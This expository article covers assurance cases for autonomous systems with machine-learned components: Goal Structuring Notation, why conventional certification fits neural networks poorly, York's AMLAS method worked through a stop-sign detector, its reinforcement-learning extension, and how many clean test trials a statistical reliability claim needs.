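# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with learned components, and the open tools for building them

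## Assurance cases and why learned components resist conventional certification

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and some medical devices have them. Developers of autonomous vehicles, robots and aircraft have adopted them too, because their machines include learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. The established methods for certifying software were designed for handwritten code and fit learned components badly.

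An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what people have observed or worked out about the system, such as test reports, analyses, proofs and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, usually through several layers of smaller claims. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" about a defined use in a defined environment. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* calls an argument without evidence unfounded and evidence without an argument unexplained.

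Standards for ordinary certification mostly list the evidence a developer must produce. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that they seldom explain why that evidence should suffice, although the committees that wrote them presumably discussed the reasons. An assurance case states those reasons explicitly.

### From Piper Alpha to York

Britain's nuclear industry wrote safety cases from the 1950s, mostly as narratives about the design and the thinking behind it. In the late 1970s its engineers were considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and they found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, this problem led them to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals, which is now the central feature of an assurance case.

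The safety case became widely known through the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the North Sea oil and gas platform started fires that destroyed it and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Presenting Cullen's report to Parliament in November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, but that the system gave too little attention to how the operator managed safety (Hansard, 1990). Cullen made 106 recommendations, chiefly that every operator should formally assess its installation and submit the result to the regulator as a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. He also recommended that regulations mainly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, though he expected to keep some detailed rules. The Offshore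 Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 put some of the main recommendations into law (HSE, 1995).

According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the safety case, because the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and was recruiting inspectors at the time.

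Early safety cases were hard to read because their arguments were scattered through long prose. In 1995, three researchers at the University of York complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases just to find the argument. York had by then begun work on a diagram language for these arguments, called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study that York submitted to Britain's national research assessment (REF), traces the notation to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument and to a style of requirements engineering that breaks goals into subgoals. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other industrial partners tried GSN in pilot projects. Users published a common standard in 2011, and the current third version dates from 2021. The term "assurance case" extends the idea of a safety case to other properties,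 such as security.

### The notation on a small example

The following example is invented. A driverless cart carries parts around a depot. A camera and a neural network look for people ahead, and the cart brakes when the network reports one. A GSN diagram for it might have these seven nodes:

- Goal G1 (a rectangle): "The cart does not strike a person in the depot." A goal is a claim.
- Context C1 (a box with rounded ends): "Indoors, lights on, dry floor, speed up to 3 metres per second, adults on foot." Context fixes the scope or the terms of a claim.
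- Strategy S1 (a parallelogram): "Argument from detection distance to stopping distance." A strategy describes how the smaller claims support the larger one.
- Assumption A1 (an oval marked A): "The cart stops within 4 metres of a report." An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support here.
- Justification J1 (an oval marked J): "The depot's traffic rules judge vehicles by separation distance." A justification gives the reason for a choice, in this case the choice of strategy.
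- Goal G2: "The network reports anyone who is visible ahead of the cart at 6 metres." This is a subgoal of G1.
- Solution Sn1 (a circle): "Report on 400 trial crossings." A solution is a pointer to a piece of evidence and makes no claim itself.

Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and run from G1 through S1 and G2 to Sn1. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context, assumption and justification. A context or assumption applies to everything beneath the node it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that node. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

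The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed. The choice between them matters less than whether the author writes the reasoning down. CAE uses different shapes, its arrows point the other way, and authors are expected to justify in writing each step from subclaims to claim. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals without stating a strategy. Rushby dislikes this because two readers may infer different reasoning.

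Any assurance case for an autonomous system depends heavily on conditions like those in C1. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain: the places, weather, light, speeds and traffic for which the makers designed the system. A claim of safety without one is close to meaningless, since almost any vehicle is dangerous somewhere. But Rushby cites work by Patrick Graydon that distinguishes three ways to read a context node such as C1. On one reading, C1 asserts that the real depot matches the description, while on a weaker one it only supplies information. If the developer intends the weaker reading and the depot manager assumes the stronger, nobody has checked whether children visit on open days or whether the cart can roll out through the loading door.

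### How conventional certification works

Suppose the cart had no camera and used a laser scanner with hand-written code. The developer would start from a written requirement, such as that the cart must command the brakes within 50 milliseconds when the scanner measures an object nearer than 6 metres. Engineers would refine that into detailed software requirements and then into code, recording the links so that anyone could trace the requirement to the lines that implement it and back. Colleagues would review each level against the one above. Testers would then write tests from the requirements.

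DO-178C, the guideline that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, follows this scheme. It grades software from Level A, where a fault could be catastrophic, down to Level E, and lists 71 objectives for Level A. ISO 26262 is a similar standard for road vehicles, with its own grades, and also calls for a safety case.

Both use structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level C of DO-178C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a combined decision, such as "object near and cart moving", can change the outcome on its own. The purpose is to find code that no test reaches. Since the tests come from the requirements, such code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

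Under DO-178C, software should implement all of its requirements and contain nothing that isn't required. This approach has served aviation well. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements. They had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly. DO-178C relies on other processes to get the requirements right.

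### What breaks when a network replaces the code

With the camera and the network back in the system, the chain of refinement stops at the requirement "report anyone visible at 6 metres". Developers train networks to find people because nobody can write down what a person looks like in terms of pixel values. For the same reason, no engineer can turn the requirement into detailed ones that a programmer could implement, so developers use a collection of labelled pictures instead.

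*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) presents this as a general feature of autonomous systems, which pursue objectives that people can define only partly or implicitly. A human driver told to go from York to London decides whatever the instruction leaves out, but an autonomous system has to make those decisions without a human's grasp of context.

Pictures make a poor specification because they define the correct output only for the cases they contain. If every worker in the training pictures wears an orange vest, the pictures fit the rule "report people" and the rule "report orange vests" equally well, and training may produce either. The operational design domain helps determine which pictures to collect, but it is written in ordinary words ("lights on", "adults on foot"), and there is no agreed way to translate those words into the numbers the network receives.

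Traceability is also lost. A network produces each answer using all of its weights together, which are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. A reviewer cannot point to the weights that implement "report a person who is kneeling", and reading them would not reveal the vest. The second direction of the check suffers most, because there is no obvious way to look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Changes are also harder to verify. A programmer who corrects one function can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but retraining may shift every weight, and the old test results would then no longer describe the current component.

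Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result is nearly worthless. The code that runs a typical network is short: it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, replaces negative results with zero and repeats. A single image runs every line and normally exercises both outcomes of the check for negative values. With different weights, the same code would detect forklifts instead of people, with the same full coverage. Coverage is meant to reveal code that no requirement calls for, but in a network the equivalent unintended behavior comes from the weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

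A developer cannot test a network on every possible picture. A modest colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, allows about 10 to the power of 2.2 million different pictures. Nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either, but a reader of the scanner program's code can see which distances it treats alike. If it compares a distance with 6 metres, tests at 5.9 and 6.1 metres therefore provide good evidence about all other distances. With a network, there is usually no such reason to let one picture stand for similar ones, and a small change of light or angle may change the answer.

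So developers fall back on statistics, usually average accuracy on pictures held back from training. Suppose the cart's network finds the person in 99.5% of 10,000 test pictures and misses 50. If those misses are scattered at random, one missed frame hardly matters, because the network will probably detect the person in the next. But suppose 100 of the pictures show someone crouching, and all 50 misses are among them. Accuracy is still 99.5%, but the network misses half of all crouching people and is likely to miss the same crouching worker in consecutive frames. The average also counts a miss at 30 metres the same as a miss at 6 metres, although only the miss at 6 metres is likely to hurt somebody.

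*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists four features of AI that challenge traditional assurance: probabilistic behaviour, dependence on data, limited explainability and adaptation. The list is reasonable but needs two qualifications. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same image, so most of the randomness comes from which images it encounters. Adaptation is a problem only where the weights change after release. Much of the traditional method also still applies, because the program that runs the network, the computer beneath it and the link to the brakes are all conventional engineering. Engineers can use DO-178C or ISO 26262 to show that the cart faithfully executes the network its developers trained, but not that the network is a good one.

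In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask which gaps in assurance must close before AI-based autonomy can achieve integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. To find these gaps, they examine the causes of uncertainty within the assurance arguments. They propose extending conventional assurance within one overall framework, and say that the extensions, in combination, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. They do not claim that developers of learned components can already offer the same assurance as developers of flight software.

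### What an explicit argument can add

DO-178C lets a developer use an alternative method, but the developer must supply a rationale showing that it meets the system's safety objectives. Rushby notes that this demand is awkward, since the guideline gives no explicit rationale for its own methods. The 2011 revision names the assurance case as one way to present such a rationale. Much of the usual evidence loses its meaning for learned components, so some argument of this kind is hard to avoid, even as standards bodies and regulators draft new rules for machine learning.

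Writing the argument down exposes problems. Rushby tried it on seven DO-178C objectives for the review of software requirements, and soon found one whose title points from the software requirements back to the system requirements, while its explanatory text points the other way. The cart's argument also has a flaw, because G1 does not follow from G2 and A1. A worker who steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead was never visible at 6 metres, so the cart can hit her even if G2 and A1 are both true. A folder of test reports would not have shown this gap. To close it, the developer needs another claim, perhaps about speed near racks.

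Rushby would go further and require every step from subclaims to claim to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if the subclaims are. The only doubt left would be whether the evidence supports the claims it is cited for, such as whether Sn1 supports G2. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. It is appealing for learned components because their weak point is usually the evidence, and a reviewer would know to look there.

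SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of what the diagram asserts. People tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. A British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006, and a public review in 2009 found that its safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Rushby worries most that a case written for one system will have few independent readers, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a standard. He would have most developers fill in templates that a community has examined. AMLAS, York's method for arguing about a single learned component, is roughly such a template.

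The diagram also cannot add to the evidence beneath it. Suppose the network detected the person in all 400 of the cart's trial crossings, and the trials were a fair sample of conditions in the depot. At the usual 95% confidence level, those results cannot exclude a miss rate of about 1 in 130. With a thousand encounters a day, that rate would mean seven or eight missed people daily. The developer can make G2 more accurate by rewording it to state this limit, but only further trials or other evidence can rule out a rate that high.

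## Building the argument for one learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for developing a learned component and its safety case together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it and applies every stage to one example, a detector that looks for stop signs in a driverless car's camera images. The example's figures are illustrative, and the article reports no measurements from a real detector.

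The method has six stages. In each, the team does some engineering, documents it, and fills in an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks. One goal in the Stage 1 pattern reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", and the team replaces the words in curly brackets with the name of its component.

| Stage | Main inputs | Work | Documents produced | Claim |
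|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of environment (B), system (C) and component (D) | Decide what the component must do for the system to be safe | Safety requirements for the component (E) | G1.1: the component satisfies E in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | B, C, E | Translate E into measurable properties of a model and validate the translation | Machine-learning safety requirements (H); validation results (J) | G2.1: the model satisfies E, because H is a valid version of E and the model satisfies H |
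| 3. Data | H | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); generation log (Q); validation results (S) | G3.1: the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | H, N, O | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient |
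| 5. Verification | H, P, V | Test the model independently, with proofs where feasible | Verification results (Z); justification of the verification data (AA) | G5.1: the model satisfies each requirement in H |
| 6. Deployment | B, C, V; platform specification (EE) | Check the platform and test the installed component | Assumptions log (DD); platform validation report (FF); integration test plan and results (GG, HH) | G6.1: the deployed component still satisfies E |

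The letters are York's, and those missing from the table belong to the six blank patterns and the six completed arguments. Including these, there are 36 documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an outside team's safety case for an emergency braking system, counts 34 in the original version. Teams usually go through the stages more than once, since a failure in Stage 5 may send them back to collect more data or reword a requirement.

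Of the six arguments, the one from Stage 5, the independent verification, directly supports the claim that the model satisfies its requirements. The arguments from Stages 3 and 4 support that claim indirectly, by giving reasons for confidence in the data and the training. They are needed because tests of a network cover very few of its possible inputs, so a reviewer also has to consider how the model was made.

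### Stage 1: what the vehicle needs from the detector

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which other engineers must derive by identifying hazards and analysing risks. The Stage 1 pattern explicitly assumes, in A1.1, that they did this properly. Later stages may reveal a hazard they missed, but the AMLAS argument isn't meant to show that they found every hazard. That belongs in the safety case for the whole system, for which York has a companion method called SACE.

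For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues reason backwards from driving. The team might take the number of signs that a careful and competent human driver misses per 1,000 miles, and divide it by the number of signs along the way. That gives a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the team must also know how many detections the decision software needs before it brakes. The distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. The result is three requirements:

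- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it identifies a stop sign where none exists is less than 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues don't show the arithmetic behind these figures, and the requirements are looser than they look. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, SR2 allows nearly 18 false stop-sign reports a minute. The decision software has to ignore brief false reports, or the car would be intolerable to ride in or drive behind.

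The wording of SR1 allows two readings. A car approaching at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames. If SR1 applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss the sign in nine of those frames. Even if those are the first nine, it will detect the sign from 76 metres. If SR1 applies to all frames pooled, the detector may miss one sign in twenty completely, from 80 metres to the junction.

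Multiplying per-frame miss rates does not rule out the second reading, because misses cluster, as they did with the depot cart's crouching workers. A branch that covers half the sign still covers it a thirtieth of a second later, and fog or a cracked lens also persists from one frame to the next. If a detector misses 5% of frames, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion only if each miss is independent.

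This affects a remedy in the 2021 guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80%. The system compensates for errors in single frames by taking the majority result over several frames. A majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time if errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if all five frames always failed together. A team can find where its own detector falls between these figures by counting each whole approach to a sign as one trial.

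### Stage 2: from metres to model scores

SR1 to SR3 apply to any technology that might detect stop signs. In Stage 2, the team translates them into properties that developers can measure on a learned model. Hawkins and colleagues call for at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. Robustness is the model's ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The team then validates the translation, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that meets the new requirements.

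For performance, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with one, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting stop signs. This is a common score for object detectors, which draw boxes around what they find and give each box a label and a confidence score. Evaluators divide the area that a detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and count the detector's box as correct if the result reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mean average precision averages that area over several kinds of object or several overlap thresholds.

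Paterson and colleagues describe the score as a weighted assessment of all three safety requirements. Such a score can hide a failure to meet any of them.

A detector that finds 92% of the signs in the test frames with no false reports, and misses the other 8% at every setting, has an average precision of 0.92. It passes MLR1 but fails the 95% requirement in SR1. In general, an average precision of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector can find at least 90% of signs at its most permissive setting. The car will run at one setting, probably a stricter one, where recall may be lower.

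A detector can also pass on average precision while exceeding the SR2 limit on false reports. Suppose half of 10,000 test frames contain one stop sign each, and the detector finds 4,750 of the signs but reports a phantom sign in 250 of the 5,000 empty frames. Its precision is 95%. If precision is no worse at stricter settings, its average precision is at least 0.9025 and it passes. But it reports phantom signs in 5% of the empty frames, five times the SR2 limit. Precision depends on the share of frames that contain stop signs, which is far lower on roads than in this test set.

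Location is the hardest, because overlap is a proportion and SR3 is in metres. Suppose the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size, using a camera image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. A sign 75 centimetres across then spans about 16 pixels at 80 metres. If the detected box is one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short, the car places the sign more than 5 metres too far away, over four times the SR3 limit. That box still overlaps the true one by about 88%, and evaluators often accept 50%.

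Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justifying. They propose to calculate distances from the video and show that an overlap bad enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. For a safety argument, the team needs to show the converse, that any error which violates SR3 also violates MLR1. Otherwise a detector can satisfy MLR1 while placing signs several metres from their true positions.

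In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. A better approach is to set separate limits, as their examples do with a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people. For the stop signs, these would be limits on recall at the setting the car will use, false reports per empty frame, and position error in metres. Average precision could then be used to compare candidate models, for which it is well suited.

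The robustness requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 over a table of driving conditions:

- rain: none, low, medium or high
- fog: none, low, medium or high
- glare angle: none, 0, 30 or 60 degrees
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
- obscuration of the sign: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

Domain experts help choose the features and their limits, and the safety case must explain why the list is sufficient. MLR2 is ambiguous in the same way as SR1. It could require the detector to reach 0.90 in every combination of conditions, or only on average across them, in which case good results in clear weather could outweigh poor ones in fog.

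### Stage 3: data as a specification

Because labelled pictures stand in for a detailed specification, AMLAS gives them separate requirements and reviews. Two claims support G3.1, the top claim of Stage 3: that the data requirements are good enough to make a satisfactory model possible, and that the data meet those requirements. Hawkins and colleagues add that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will be safe.

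The data requirements cover four properties. **Relevance** is how well the data match the setting in which the component will work. For the stop signs, the images must represent what the vehicle's own camera would see (DR1) and contain only signs found on UK roads (DR2). The worked example uses German images taken with a different camera. The team justifies the camera by its comparable performance and identical resolution, and removes images of signs that UK roads don't have. This satisfies DR2 as written, but the data still lack any British signs that German roads don't have. The detector is also trained on roads where most signs stand on the right, although it will work in a country where most stand on the left.

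**Accuracy** means that the data are correct, especially the labels that people add by hand. DR3 requires each box to contain the entire stop sign, even if the sign is partly hidden. The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their work. Labelling deserves this attention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

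**Balance** concerns the number of samples of each kind. DR4 requires an equal number for every sign in the highway code. Warnings about particular animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class and discards some of the plentiful speed-limit samples. The component can then no longer tell one animal warning from another, and the team has to explain in the safety case why that is harmless. Data with equal classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

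**Completeness** means covering the conditions in which the component must work. DR5 requires samples of "each viable combination" of the features in the list above. Three of the features have four levels each and the other three have three, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations before the team removes those that cannot occur.

DR5 doesn't specify how many samples each combination needs, so a single picture of each would satisfy it. But to show, at 95% confidence, that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in every combination, the team would need 59 different signs per combination, even if the detector never missed one. That is about 102,000 signs in total for stop signs alone. Extra frames of the same sign don't count, for the reason given under SR1.

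In the worked example, the team checks how often each feature appears, finds too little heavy rain, and adds synthetic images. This addresses the shortage of rain but doesn't show whether the data include a damaged sign in heavy rain after dark. Hawkins and colleagues are more realistic in the guidance, where 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration give 16,856 combinations. They accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask the team to identify what is missing and explain why the gaps don't matter.

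A team could borrow a compromise from ordinary software testing and cover every pair of feature values, which here takes only about 20 combinations. But the dangerous cases may involve more than two features. Paterson and colleagues, for example, suggest testing fog, an obscured sign and low light together.

### Keeping the verification data hidden

Stage 3 produces three datasets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data, which the developers must not see.

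Part of the reason is that a network can learn to handle almost any particular picture. Developers who know that the verification set contains a stop sign behind a bus shelter can add that picture, or one like it, to the training data. The model then passes, but it may still miss signs behind hedges and parked vans. The picture was useful only as a sample of all partly hidden signs, and it no longer represents them once the developers train for it.

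Developers also want data that represent normal operation, while verifiers look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data tend to over-represent difficult cases and need not be balanced or complete. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their pattern, in which G3.1 covers all three data sets and relies on claims that the data are balanced and complete. A team using the pattern should write separate requirements for the verification set.

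It also makes the results harder to use. If a third of the verification images show fog, the miss rate on those images is a poor estimate of the miss rate on an ordinary drive. A pass on such a set is reassuring, but after a failure the team needs to know how common each condition is to tell whether the detector would fall short of 95% on the road.

The hidden verification set also becomes less secret each time a model fails, because the developers learn something about it when the verifiers explain the failure. Teams that follow AMLAS can expect several rounds of this, so a careful team needs fresh verification data for the later ones.

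### Stages 4 and 5: choosing a model and trying to break it

In Stage 4 the developers produce the trained model, a log of the decisions behind it, and its results on the internal test data. Claim G4.1 rests on those results and on three claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were each appropriate.

The team chooses YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, to detect stop signs because others have used it successfully in driving. To save time, the team starts from weights trained for an autonomous truck. Paterson and colleagues justify this by the belief that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes, and the log should record that belief. But a truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's, and a reviewer would want evidence that this doesn't matter.

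Training involves chance, so repeated runs give different models, and several may pass. The team plots their missed signs against their false reports and picks a model for which any candidate with fewer errors of one kind has more of the other. The article returns to SR1 and SR2 directly at this step, which is another sign that MLR1 is a poor substitute for them. Because the chosen model is the best of many candidates, its score is partly luck. The internal test results are an optimistic estimate of how it will perform, and the team needs the unseen data of Stage 5 for a fair one.

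In Stage 5, the verifiers must carry out at least one verification activity for every requirement in H. They may use tests, mathematical proofs or both. If they use tests, they must argue that the data were adequate and that the test platform resembled the real one. If they use proofs, they must argue that the formal property captures the meaning of the requirement. A further claim, G5.2, is that verification was independent of development.

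The main concern in the example is fog, which the detector is meant to handle at least as well as a highly competent human driver. The verifiers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to their images until the model no longer meets MLR1. In the article's plot, which the caption labels as illustrative, that point is a fog level of 0.5. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement for fog. But 0.5 is a setting in a mathematical model of fog, so the team must work out how many metres of visibility it corresponds to before comparing it with real weather or with a human driver.

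### Stage 6: putting the model in the car

The model that passed Stage 5 may differ slightly from the one that goes into the car. In the example, the developers trained it with the TensorFlow library, but the car's small computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights with less precision. The team reruns its verification on the car's hardware to show that the reduced model still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. Checking against these original requirements is right, and it gives the team a last chance to catch a detector that passed MLR1 but fails one of them.

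In the 2021 version, this stage required the team to predict the model's erroneous outputs, record them in an erroneous behaviour log, and argue that the rest of the system would tolerate them, for example through frame voting. The 2025 version replaces that log with an assumptions log, which covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model should expect. The team now argues that platform differences do no harm, that integration tests pass, and that somebody will manage any assumption violated during operation, which requires monitoring.

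The new version is clearer about hardware. But its argument pattern no longer has a goal for the mistakes a model makes when it is working as intended, although the article's text still calls for recovery mechanisms. SR1 allows misses in one frame out of twenty, so the safety case has to argue that the car stays safe despite them. A team using the 2025 pattern would do well to restore the old goal.

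### What York leaves open

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for models that finish training before release. Paterson and colleagues exclude generative systems such as large language models for now. They also list open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data properties in terms of safety, and how to check that the requirements and evidence stay valid during a system's life. Other groups have applied the method to several systems, but applying it to larger real-world deployments remains future work.

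The question about metrics is the most serious of these. Stages 3, 4 and 5 all take H as an input, so a faulty translation in Stage 2 affects the data, the training and the tests. The stop-sign example shows that even the method's designers can easily make such a mistake.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) objects that AMLAS does not discuss computer support for constructing a case or maintaining it after a change. York had released a prototype tool for constructing cases in May 2022, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Maintenance is harder, because a retrained model means a new V, which puts X, Z and HH out of date. If new pictures prompted the retraining, most of Stage 3 needs to be reviewed again too.

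### Reliability, and components that act

*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* introduces AMLAS-r, an extension of AMLAS for cases where the operating environment changes after development, for instance through frost or dimmer light. The paper defines a component as reliable if such changes leave its performance "reasonably unaffected", and criticises AMLAS for not dealing with them sufficiently. MLR2 is an attempt to deal with them, but it covers only a list of specified conditions, which doesn't include frost.

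*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) takes a different approach to making a numerical claim for classifiers. It combines evidence of robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. A deliberately difficult verification set lacks that information. Overall reliability, like average accuracy, can still hide a weakness, such as poor performance in fog when fog is rare, so a reliability claim also needs a requirement like MLR2.

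Reinforcement learning calls for bigger changes. In this kind of training a component, or agent, tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. It generates its own data during training, so there is no fixed set of labelled pictures to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of training as AMLAS-RL. Stage 3 now uses a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers don't see, in place of the three data sets. The four data properties apply mostly to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce real dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment.

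Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of hitting an obstacle no higher than 0.1. The agent controls the whole vehicle, so these requirements need no translation in Stage 2, and a gap like the one between SR1 and MLR1 cannot arise.

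In 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 timesteps per mission in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in 7.56% of trials. The developers then passed it to the verifiers, who found that it did about as well in 500 random trials. The verifiers also ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. In these, the vehicle succeeded 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.48 timesteps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two of its requirements in this situation and advise returning to Stage 3. This shows why verifiers should choose difficult cases that the developers haven't seen.

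However, a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so it didn't show that the vehicle met the 60% requirement. A rate of 57.6% in only 250 trials doesn't show that the vehicle failed it, either. The team also compares the limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones with an average over missions, but many missions could exceed 20 even when the average is 15.94. The average of 23.48 does show that some missions exceeded the limit.

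The verifiers also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The paper uses one code for a collision and another for reaching the goal, but swaps them when it states the properties to check. As printed, the properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only with the intended codes, so the mistake is probably just in the printed formulas. The Stage 5 justification for formal properties should catch this kind of mistake.

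Newer driving systems take camera images and ordinary-language instructions as input and produce driving actions directly. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier safety-case approaches don't cover the hazards this creates, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. They propose two new argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. To fill in the patterns, they consider what an instruction could lead to in nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. Their worked example is a safety case for SimLingo, in which a context node limits the argument to a driving simulator.

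## Tests, proofs and runtime monitors as evidence

AMLAS lets a team verify its model with tests, proofs or both, and expects monitoring to catch assumptions that fail during operation. A runtime monitor is software that checks, while the system runs, whether a component or its inputs stay within the limits assumed in the argument. Each kind of evidence supports a different sort of claim. For the depot cart, a developer might use them like this:

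| Evidence | What a good result establishes | Main assumptions | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials without a failure | An upper limit on the failure rate | Trials are independent and resemble operation | The network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the depot |
| Search for failures in simulation | Specific failures and their causes | The simulator resembles the depot | Low evening light no longer causes the misses that testers found |
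| Proof about the network | No input in a defined set violates a property | The set contains the inputs that matter, and the proof tool is correct | No change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel hides the person in these 500 pictures |
| Runtime monitor | A limit on false alarms and a measured detection rate | Normal inputs resemble the calibration data | The cart stops when its camera images become unfamiliar |

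### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher at a confidence level of 1 − α, a developer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to α:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, p is 0.001 and α is 0.05. The formula gives 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by p. This is why the cart's miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130 after 400 clean crossings. A limit of 1 in a million would take about three million trials.

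The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 2,995 trials would all pass at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the component has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before testing.

The formula applies only if the developer fixes the test plan in advance. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 trials. A team that retrains after each failure and restarts the count gets several chances to pass by luck. If it tries 14 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

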